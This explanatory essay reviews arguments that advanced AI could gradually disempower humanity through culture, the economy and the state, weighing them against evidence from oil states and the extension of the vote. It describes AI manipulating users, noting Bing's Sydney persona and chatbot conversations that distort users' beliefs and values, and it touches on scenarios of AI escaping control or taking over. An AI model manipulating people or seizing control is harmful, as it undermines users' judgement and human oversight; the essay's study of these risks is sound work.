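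Duvenaud expects governments to restrict freedom even if no tyrant takes over. Most people today are too busy to block roads all day, but if 30 or 40 per cent of them had no work and had AI to help them organise, he thinks the state would collapse unless it limited protest. It would also lose one reason for letting people move about freely, since they would no longer have to get to their jobs. Wiblin noticed a tension here, since these people are supposed to be losing their political power, yet the government fears them more than ever. If protest could bring down the state, people would still have a great deal of leverage, and the government might have to meet their demands unless it had already automated its police.

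### A culture that people no longer carry

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs, stories and songs as variants that compete to spread, a bit like genes. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spread partly because it helped the people who adopted it. Harmful ideas also spread, but those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. This protection was weak and often cruel, but it limited how destructive an idea could be.

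AI gives culture another way to spread. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper that builds on this argument, describes three ways in which AI could displace people:

- AI produces stories, music and analysis more cheaply than people do and tailors them to each reader, so human creators lose their audience and their income.
- AI selects what people see, as recommendation algorithms already do, and so shapes which ideas spread.
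- AI takes the place of other people in conversation, as a companion, therapist, mentor or debating partner. Sahoo considers this the most profound change, because people work out their values by talking to one another.

Sahoo calls it "memetic capture" when these displacements go so far that culture no longer responds to what people want and people cannot recognise the change.

Individuals would often have good reasons to go along with this. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people lack easy access to limitless patience and affection, which AI can supply. As more of social life runs through AI, people who avoid it also miss out on more. People slowly learned to resist manipulation through spam and social media, but AI may produce new forms of manipulation faster than they can learn to resist them.

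Human culture could even flourish during relative disempowerment. The paper compares this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make remarkable work and reach wider audiences, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems make culture mostly for one another and people can no longer follow it, or people become a resource in ideological struggles they don't understand. An ideology that harmed its human followers could survive because AI would keep spreading it.

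The main example so far is small. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it could slip into a volatile and sometimes manipulative character called Sydney. Their posted conversations and the newspaper coverage ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an early case of a cultural pattern that AI reproduces easily, though they accept that the harm was slight. Even in this case, people were responsible for much of the spread, because they found Sydney interesting and kept writing about it. Companies now usually modify their models to stop the character from appearing.

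There is better evidence about effects on individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Douglas and Duvenaud also worked on the study, and Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic. The tool rated whether a conversation could lead a person to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In one pattern, users had Claude write entire romantic exchanges, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

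Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had chosen to rate, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to grow, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not say why, and a change in who was giving feedback might explain it. They also found that users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters for the fourth claim, about systems that already reward harmful outcomes, because companies use human ratings to train their models. If people like answers that weaken their judgement, training can produce more of them.

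The study measured conversations, though, and the thesis is about whole societies. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two, which they did not test. In their account, people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI. If those teams' work reflects human values less well but still wins on price or quality, more and more of the work that shapes the economy and culture will drift away from those values.

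Sahoo thinks cultural loss is especially dangerous because it is hard to notice. People know when they cannot find a job, but if their wishes have changed, they have nothing to complain about. This idea is hard to test, because it fits a contented public as well as an angry one. Sahoo's proposed index would help because it does not rely on complaints. It would include measures such as how much of people's attention goes to works made by AI and how much of their social time they spend with other people. The paper also contains some short proofs about Sahoo's plan for regulating AI in culture, which Sahoo offers as a proof of concept. One of them is nearly trivial, since it shows that a new kind of product does no cultural harm while regulators keep it off the market.

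### How repairing one system can weaken another

These systems often keep one another in check now. For example, the state can step in if the economy fails people. People might hope this will continue, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing a problem in one system can shift the burden to another. Their main example is redistribution.

Suppose that AI takes most of the jobs in a democracy, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This partly repairs the economy, because people can buy coffee again and firms have a reason to sell it to them. But the government no longer depends on its citizens' work for revenue, so it has less reason to serve them and they have lost a means of putting pressure on it. The government can also now put pressure on them, because what they can buy depends on political decisions.

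Duvenaud adds that the payments could turn people against each other. When people create their own wealth, one person can succeed without making anyone else worse off. If they all live off a fixed budget, he told Wiblin, they are like baby birds cheeping for the same food, and each has a reason to want the others to have less of a voice. He conceded that this doesn't hold if people can get the budget raised.

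Suppose citizens see the danger and win referendums on the size of the payments. This gives them more power over the state, but it also makes state policy depend more directly on what voters believe, and therefore on culture. The companies that pay the tax would want voters to think it is too high, and they are well placed to persuade them, since companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites. If voters ask the government to police such persuasion, officials gain power over what people may hear, including what they hear about the government. If nobody polices it and the persuasion works, the payments shrink, people buy less, and companies have less reason to serve them. An earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026), describes a scenario in which, after about thirty years of such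 loops, elections still take place but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend.

There is evidence for individual links in this chain. For example, tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence government policy and public attitudes. The claims that the links will form a loop and that the loop will run only one way are inferences. The tobacco case is also evidence that such influence can be reversed, because many governments eventually raised cigarette taxes and restricted advertising, and attitudes to smoking changed.

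Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this objection more generally in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out most of the conflict that disruptive technology tends to cause, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 for rules on AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as the paper puts it, because countries differ. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds and with different results.

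Jedlička is right that the paper gives little space to the separate question of whether resistance would come in time. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss countermeasures, such as a tax on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more value is lost by following a rule, the more firms gain by evading it. Differences between countries do not reassure them either, because if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least say. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that countries that hold back will lose a lot economically, and neither side estimates how much.

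### From powerlessness to extinction

The argument is weakest at the sixth claim, which goes from disempowerment to the possibility that people cannot survive. In their summary, Kulveit and colleagues reason in one sentence that the loss of power would be global and permanent and that people need substantial resources to flourish, so extinction or something similar could plausibly follow. The passages on absolute disempowerment add competition for land and energy. But people can survive on much less than they need to flourish, and the paper doesn't show why they would fail to get even that.

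Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction and permanent disempowerment require different arguments. Human populations live in many places and in very different conditions, and some would probably adapt even to an extreme disaster, so anyone who predicts extinction has to show why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. An argument for permanent disempowerment has to show that people would hand over important decisions, lose real influence and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Showing that people hand over decisions is not enough, because they may still be able to replace the systems they rely on.

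Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, while the machine economy keeps doubling in size. Eventually, land, energy or some other basic resource runs short. By then, letting a few dozen people live on an acre of land might seem criminally decadent when a government or an economy could use the same acre and sunlight to run millions of virtual beings. His historical parallel is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

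The parallel with aristocrats and kings supports relative disempowerment much better than extinction. By Duvenaud's account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. Kings lost nearly all their power, but some of their descendants still live in palaces. He admitted to Wiblin that it may be very cheap to keep humans alive, and that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they would not keep a small rent forever. People could keep it if they still owned the AI or if the AI's owners chose to pay it. Kulveit and colleagues would still call the result an existential catastrophe if people had permanently lost the power to shape their future. 80,000 Hours is less sure, and notes that a society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia to the people in it.

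Duvenaud nevertheless puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By this he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is broader than extinction. In the future he considers most likely, gradual disempowerment does only part of the damage, and then people fail to keep AI under control or a much faster takeover finishes the process.

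## Why governments and companies might stop investing in people

Kulveit and colleagues cover the economy, the state and culture together. Rudolf Laine, who wrote the year-by-year scenario that runs to 2040, makes a narrower argument about money with his co-author Luke Drago. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, ask what governments and companies get back when they spend money on ordinary people. They think the answer is a great deal today, and very little once AI does the work. The argument is a chain of incentives:

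1. Firms replace their staff with AI, starting with the most junior.
2. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI, chips, land and energy.
3. Governments start to live off taxes on those owners and need workers' taxes less.
4. Schools, roads and safety nets no longer pay for themselves.
5. People without work or income have little left to bargain with when they ask for such spending.

The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work, so it needs only enough workers to extract and export that resource. Political scientists dispute how well oil states fit this pattern. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil for two reasons. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to build up other industries,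 while AI keeps improving. AI could also eventually replace the clerks and soldiers that even oil states need.

The argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. The two authors expect AI to improve gradually and a shortage of capable robots to hold back the physical economy. They think a slower pace makes it more likely that several companies and countries share the lead.

### Replacing staff from the bottom up

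The chain starts in large office-based firms, where a few senior people sit above many junior ones and the work needs no robots. Such firms recruit graduates every year, give them the simplest tasks and promote some of them as older staff leave. A laptop made an analyst more productive but could do nothing without the analyst. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that takes instructions in plain English, works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any junior employee, and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the person. They expect firms to respond in six stages:

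1. Companies hire fewer entry-level staff. This is the easiest saving, because nobody loses a job.
2. Better systems arrive. Entry-level hiring ends, and hiring for the next grade up shrinks fast.
3. A recession or a bad quarter gives firms an occasion for layoffs. The lowest layer disappears and the cuts begin to reach managers.
4. AI does almost every job in the company. Shareholders demand the savings because rivals have already made them.
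5. Only the top executives remain, giving direction to a vast number of AI agents.
6. In a few firms, the board decides that AI would run the company better than the executives do, and replaces them too.

They call the last stage their most speculative. Good judgement, long-range planning and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead for years.

They also concede that many things could slow the process, including regulation, unions, sceptical managers or investors, and the price of AI. A firm is under little pressure to automate if its competitors are not doing so, and without a downturn it may never have an occasion to lay people off. Technology companies could automate early, while industries that sell prestige or personal relationships might keep their senior staff much longer.

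These barriers do least to stop the first stage, because unions and employment law mostly protect people who already have jobs, and a firm can simply leave a vacancy open. The later stages depend on AI learning to do senior work, which competition between firms cannot guarantee. Firms train their future managers through entry-level work, so a firm that stops recruiting will run short of experienced people some years later. If AI still can't do their jobs by then, the firm will have to start hiring again. Employment data from 2025 and 2026 can therefore be used to test only the first stage.

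### When money can buy talent

Drago and Laine think money will matter more once machines do all the work, though some people expect the opposite. Their reason is that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Brilliant engineers are rare, and it is hard to recognise one without being a good engineer yourself. The best people also often care more about their subject than about pay. As a result, investors with enormous funds end up betting on a few founders who have little except skill.

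AI that replaces labour would remove these obstacles. Anyone who can afford the chips could run a copy of a proven AI researcher. Competition between copies would lower the price, and an AI mathematician would check dull code without objecting. Capital (factories, data centres, software and the money that pays for them) could then substitute for almost any kind of labour.

People who start with no money would lose their main routes to power. An investment fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies instead of looking for founders to back. Scientists might lose their advantage over AI early, since AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Thinkers such as Keynes and Rawls became influential partly because original ideas were rare, and a flood of AI-written ideologies could drown out their successors. The two authors expect politics to be among the least affected careers, because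 most people will want a human in the job and politicians make the rules.

If talent no longer leads to power, whoever owns capital when the change comes has a permanent advantage. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would redistribute that capital, and cite Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, in which large reductions came from disasters such as wars and plagues. In their best case, the world resembles a much richer but more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well from a huge pool of wealth that nobody's work produced, but ambitious people can compete only in local social and political games. People explain their family's high status with lines like "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". Country of birth matters more than it does now, since states would struggle to extend payments to non-citizens and would have lost the main economic reason to admit immigrants. In a worse case, a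 few AI trillionaires hold almost unchecked power, and in the worst case humanity goes extinct.

"Permanent" is a strong claim, because fortunes need courts and police to protect them, and a government with an automated army could take a trillionaire's data centres. The exception for politics also matters a lot, because people without money would still have at least one route to power if they could win elections and rewrite the tax laws. Social positions would become fixed only if the wealthy also controlled politics.

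### What a pupil is worth to the state

Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations look after people now. People provide a return, as taxpayers or profitable employees, and they affect who keeps power, by voting or threatening to revolt. Silicon Valley companies did their programmers' laundry because a programmer who left would cost them money, and states build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. People often object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree that many would, but ask who would still have a reason to fund the school.

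As an invented example, suppose that schooling one child costs a state $150,000 and raises the tax that child later pays by $250,000 over a lifetime, a net gain of $100,000. If AI then removes 80 per cent of the extra tax, because education no longer leads to a much better-paid job, the state gets back $50,000 and loses $100,000 on each pupil. The state would break even if AI removed 40 per cent of the extra tax, so schooling could stop paying for itself long before work disappears.

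Few finance ministers invest in people for the sake of future tax revenue, because the cost comes now and the tax arrives over several decades. Competition between states is a more plausible mechanism. Drago and Laine borrow a model from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues, in which states must adopt whatever arrangements keep them competitive. When weapons were made of scarce bronze, a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, so power spread more widely. In the industrial era, free and educated citizens have made states stronger. If AI ends that advantage, states that keep investing in people may fall behind.

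Suppose that closing the schools would make the government lose the next election. It would then have a reason to keep them open at a loss of $100,000 per pupil, and with large revenues from AI it could easily afford to. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensions and health care for retired people, who vote, though most will never repay the money in tax. So for schooling to end, it would not be enough for the financial return to disappear. The government would also have to stop depending on voters.

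Drago and Laine argue that some autocrats share oil wealth because they fear a revolt, and that automated surveillance and weapons, which also worry Kulveit and colleagues, could leave them with little to fear. The argument is weaker for democracies. Citizens would lose the bargaining power that comes from their economic output, and a country that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind its rivals. Yet Drago and Laine credit Norway's success to the strong democratic institutions it built before it found oil, and they conclude that democracy is probably necessary for breaking the "intelligence curse". Their argument therefore depends less on economics than its name suggests, because a democracy could lose the entire return on schooling and keep its schools, as long as elections still decided what the government did.

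The two authors suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and the authors think the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues look like those two. That would be good evidence that a state no longer needs its workers' taxes, but not that people had lost political influence, since Norway relies heavily on oil and still looks after its citizens.

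### Wages when machines can do every task

The schooling example assumes that AI wipes out most of what education adds to pay. The essays' account of falling wages relies mainly on *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform every task a human can. The two economists' work also inspired Kulveit and colleagues' simple wage model. Korinek and Suh divide work into tiny tasks that never change but differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity as well as a person can, and that level rises exponentially. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

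Wages then depend on a race between automation and the build-up of capital. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds workers into the tasks that machines can't do yet, which lowers them. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, labour stays scarce as long as

capital per worker > Φ / (1 − Φ).

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do 60.8 per cent of tasks at the start, so the ratio of tasks they can do to tasks they can't is about 1.6. Labour is scarce as long as capital per worker is above this ratio. It starts at 4.6, and workers receive 66 per cent of income. If capital never grew, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 per cent of tasks. From then on, a worker would earn no more than a unit of capital does, and the wage would be almost two-thirds below its starting level.

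The outcome varies greatly between their four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | More each year, but never everything | They keep rising, with output growing by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
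| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, with a long tail of hard ones left | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Drago and Laine overstate Korinek and Suh's results when they write that wages plummet "by default", though they mention the recovery in a caption. Korinek and Suh give no probabilities, and the lasting collapses follow from assuming that human abilities have a limit that machines reach. If there is no such limit, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the values in their simulations and a constant savings rate, wages rise forever as long as AI takes over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios for policymakers, also warns that automation can lower wages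 if it happens too fast, even if it is never complete.

This supports the view that a slow pace protects workers, but only if nothing else runs short. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. However, wages do better if AI also speeds up technological progress, or if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

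The essays also cite Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who guessed that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. One of his reasons is that AI can work for less than the cost of a person's food.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more optimistic about pay. In its model, AI can eventually do all work, but computing power remains scarce, so a worker is still worth up to the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because workers as a group could always produce things as they did then. If they would produce more that way, a competitive economy would already have them doing so. The proof covers only workers as a group, so individual workers can still lose. It also fails if the group has to compete with the AI economy for land or other finite resources,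 although Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of many of these.

Labour's share of income still falls to zero because computing power keeps growing much faster than the human population. The world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and Restrepo cites an estimate that this could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so all the brains on Earth together would perform about 10²⁸ at most. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but with that much computing power, output would hardly change.

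Much of the disagreement about wages comes from which economy full automation is compared with. Restrepo compares it with an economy that has no automation. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage is the same when machines can do every task as when they can do none, but it is higher in between, where the world is now. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore consider it much less certain that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that the owners of AI could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive the value of what they produce.

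Two papers find that pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages, though inequality could grow and some sectors could lose out. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI raises wages and lowers labour's share as long as it can replace labour fairly easily but not too easily, and places today's economy in that range.

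These results are evidence against the claim that most people will be unable to support themselves. They weaken the claim about leverage less, because a state could collect more tax from each worker than it does today and still get nearly all its revenue elsewhere. They also complicate the schooling example. If $150,000 of schooling still adds $250,000 to a pupil's lifetime tax, it pays for itself, however small a part of the budget that tax becomes. A government looking only at money would then cut schools only if it could earn more by spending the $150,000 on something else, such as data centres.

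Investors also need workers because workers' savings help finance automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models the point at which income from machines and AI is enough to pay for further automation. Before that point, very rapid automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages that fund it. Afterwards, automation can continue without workers' savings, and investors may start to rely less on them while they are still worth using. Near full automation, labour income may shrink or remain substantial, and people in the few remaining jobs could earn more than before. Savings give workers little leverage, though, because savers rarely act together.

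### A programme to keep people useful

Drago and Laine don't consider the intelligence curse inevitable. They want better institutions but think institutions alone would not be stable, because the organisations that maintain them would be losing their reasons to care about people. Their programme, "avert, diffuse, democratise", therefore also tries to keep people economically useful.

"Avert" means preventing AI catastrophes without putting AI under one authority. A pandemic engineered with AI would bring calls for such centralisation, which *The Intelligence Curse* considers the most likely way to trigger the curse. It proposes defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and using AI to rewrite insecure old software. It also supports research on obedient AI, and recommends that governments fund all this on the scale of Operation Warp Speed,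 the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

"Diffuse" means getting AI into many people's hands. At first, developers would focus on tools that make people better at their work, which would delay AI replacing them. Later, each person would have an AI trained closely on their knowledge and judgement. That AI would earn money for them, and the state would tax their income. The law would bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

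"Democratise" covers campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. AI could help by tracing which companies lobbied for a bill. Governments would also prepare for a time when many people produce little of economic value, for example by creating a public fund that owns part of the automated companies and pays citizens directly.

The proposal depends mostly on the second part, which is also the hardest to believe in for the long run. A personal AI earns money only while its owner knows something that a company's own AI cannot easily learn. Price could also be a problem, since a system that costs $20,000 a year is cheap for an employer replacing a worker but too expensive for most individuals. Drago and Laine accept that this is not a permanent fix. They want to delay the problem long enough for more people to come to own part of the AI economy and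 for voters to organise while they still have leverage.

They add that states would still have a reason to invest in people even if only a small fraction remained economically useful, because nobody knows in advance which children will be exceptional. With the invented figures above, schooling a hundred children costs $15 million. If only one of them ever pays extra tax, that person has to pay at least that much for the state to break even.

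The first two parts of the programme can also conflict, because spreading powerful AI gives dangerous people access to it. Drago returned to this tension between centralised safety and democratisation in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), which also covered economic warning signs and how automation is hindered by tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. By then, he and Laine had founded Workshop Labs to build AI aligned to individual users while protecting their data. According to MATS's *Luke Drago*, a profile on the site of an AI safety research programme, the company has since joined Thinking Machines, another AI developer, where Drago is now on the technical staff. MATS's *Rudolf Laine* lists Laine in the same position.

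## What oil states and the spread of the vote show about economic leverage

Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful because they think governments look after the people they need, a premise Kulveit and colleagues also rely on. No state runs on AI yet, so the best evidence comes from earlier changes in how much rulers needed their people. Oil income has let some governments tax their citizens very little. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, other governments came to need mass armies or to fear mass revolts, and many extended the vote.

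### What oil money does for a ruler

The term "resource curse" covers several harms, including slow growth, corruption and civil war. The political version is that oil makes countries less democratic, or keeps them undemocratic. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, drew three explanations from earlier case studies, many of them about the Middle East:

- A government with oil income can tax people lightly, which gives them less reason to demand a say. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and use its money to keep independent groups from forming.
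- It can spend more on soldiers and police, and so repress people who want democracy.
- Oil can make a country rich without creating many educated, specialised workers, whose skills give them bargaining power against elites elsewhere.

The point about skilled workers comes closest to the worry about AI. Most of the later debate, though, has been about government money.

Ross used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted a country's democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. An increase of one standard deviation in oil exports was associated with a score 0.49 points lower, and a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect. Food exports did not, which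 fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little income.

The evidence for the separate explanations was weaker. The estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17 per cent when Ross accounted for how much revenue governments raised from ordinary taxes, and by 6 per cent when he accounted for military spending. Oil exporters spent more on their militaries but did not have more soldiers.

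Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and a comparison between countries can mistake the effects of those differences for an effect of oil. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used a method that removes fixed differences between countries.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, built their challenge on this problem. They collected data going back to 1800, and their main model compares each of 163 countries with itself over time. An extra $1,000 of oil income per person went with a tiny rise of 0.055 points a year on a 100-point democracy scale, whereas a resource curse would produce a fall. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and found the pattern a curse would produce in only eight of them.

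Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data. They objected that although many of the 53 countries had become more democratic, countries without oil had done so much faster. They also objected that two centuries of data hid a recent change. Until the late 1960s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The table gives the yearly chance that a country became democratic, before and after about 1980.

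| Period | Oil income under $100 per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a country without oil would have about a 53 per cent chance of becoming democratic within twenty years, compared with about 27 per cent for a country with oil. The regression results are less consistent because they depend on the year chosen for the start of the change. One standard deviation more oil income lowers the democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Andersen and Ross think nationalisation explains the change but say they cannot prove it.

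If they are right, it matters a lot who collects the money. Oil did little for autocrats as long as foreign companies kept the profits. AI income also goes to private companies first, so the comparison with oil states would apply fully only to a government that funded itself from that income.

### How strong the evidence is now

Two reviews of this literature reach different conclusions. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, mainly since the 1970s. He cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies in which oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. He also rejects the explanation that bad governments pump more oil, because companies avoid investing in badly governed countries, which therefore tend to find and extract less oil than they otherwise would.

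*Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) argues that political scientists have mistaken events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide rule. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, most African ones have made some progress and then stalled, and Indonesia and Mexico are no longer dictatorships. The curse, if there is one, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Smith and Waldner argue that the small states among them are a biased sample of survivors, and when they correct for this they find no curse. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

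The dispute is partly about how to treat a handful of very rich monarchies, and more regressions on the same countries may not settle it. A more useful test for the AI argument is what happens when oil revenue falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their year of peak production. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Much of the world was becoming more democratic in the same decades, so that figure alone proves little. But after 15 years, their democracy scores were about 9 points out of 100 higher than the general trend among these producers would predict. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive.

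These governments had to make more concessions after they lost outside income, which is some of the best evidence for the premise. They remained much less democratic than countries without oil, however. The evidence is also less reassuring about AI than it looks, because income from AI may never peak.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns autocracies that stay autocratic. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found oil has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. In most of the slow AI scenarios, democracies lose their accountability, and the oil statistics give little support for that change.

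### Norway, Botswana and countries that fared worse

Norway adopted parliamentary government in 1884, and all adults could vote by 1913. Oil companies found its first big field in 1969, so the money went to a government that voters could already remove. Voters have continued to replace governments since then.

But Norway was also fairly rich by then, and it is hard to tell which of the two protected it. Ross estimated that a $10 billion oil find in a country of twenty million people would lower the country's score on his democracy scale by 0.93 points if income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if income was $8,000.

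Botswana is more informative because it was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first large diamond deposit. By the mid-1990s its mineral exports were 35 per cent of GDP, slightly more than Saudi Arabia's oil exports. It has held regular elections since independence. *An African Success Story* (2003), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, gives some of the credit to older tribal assemblies, where people could criticise their chiefs. Yet nobody could be certain that voters could remove the government until 2024, when the party that had won every previous election lost heavily and handed over power. That happened after a slump in diamond sales, when the government was short of money.

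Nigeria fared much worse, but its army had overthrown an elected government in January 1966, before the oil boom. Oil money then strengthened rulers who were already unaccountable. Venezuela had elected governments from 1958, and some scholars credit oil money with keeping its democracy stable for decades. It nationalised the oil industry in 1976 and is now an authoritarian state. Many things besides oil went wrong there, but the case shows that democratic institutions do not always survive, even when they were in place before the state took control of the oil.

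The newest test of the resource curse is Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people where ExxonMobil found vast offshore deposits in 2015. Between 2020 and 2025, oil more than quadrupled the national budget. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, chose Guyana because it was a fragile democracy, where the curse should appear if it exists. The ruling party delayed an election that the constitution required, lost it in March 2020 and refused to leave office for five months.

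Swenson and Schmoll nevertheless blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country, and parties with little commitment to democracy. Guyana had both problems long before it had oil, and most of the delay came before much oil money had arrived. They call the result "politics with resources". Their explanation is convincing for 2020, but it is too early to say how a far larger budget will affect the government, which now controls that budget and won again in 2025.

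Swenson and Schmoll also cite research finding that oil is very unlikely to do harm in countries that had good institutions before discovering it. Most cases other than Venezuela fit this finding, but there are few of them, and none of these governments stopped needing its people. Norway still raises most of its revenue from sources other than oil and staffs its schools, hospitals and army with Norwegians, so its example shows that a democracy can survive needing its citizens somewhat less.

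### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson also have a theory of why elites shared power in the first place. They set it out in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and more fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Their model has a rich elite that governs and a poorer majority that cannot vote but can sometimes revolt. A revolution destroys part of the economy and gives the rest to the majority. If the elite receives a share θ of all income and a revolution would destroy a share μ, the majority has 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ afterwards. Revolt therefore pays when

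θ > μ.

People can organise a revolt only at certain times. A war or a recession may give them a temporary opportunity. While the threat of revolt lasts, the elite can use force, hand out money, or extend the vote so that the majority sets taxes from then on.

Money is the obvious choice, but people know that the payments may stop once they have gone home. Suppose a citizen earns y a year and receives an extra T in any year when revolt threatens. Let q be the chance that the threat returns in any later year, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. If revolution would give the citizen R a year, temporary payments are enough only when

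y + [1 − β(1 − q)] × T ≥ R.

An invented example uses y = 50, T = 20, R = 60 and β = 0.95. If the threat returns in one year out of ten, the payments make the citizen's position worth only 52.9 a year, so revolt, at 60, is the better choice. If it returns in six years out of ten, the position is worth 62.4 and the citizen accepts the payments. The vote would bring the extra 20 every year, making the position worth 70. The elite therefore has to offer the vote when the threat is real but rare. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong and permanent socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

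The elite may still prefer repression if force costs less than the taxes voters would impose. Those taxes would be higher in a very unequal country, so inequality can make the elite more willing to use force as well as making people more willing to revolt. Cheap automated policing would also make repression more attractive to the elite.

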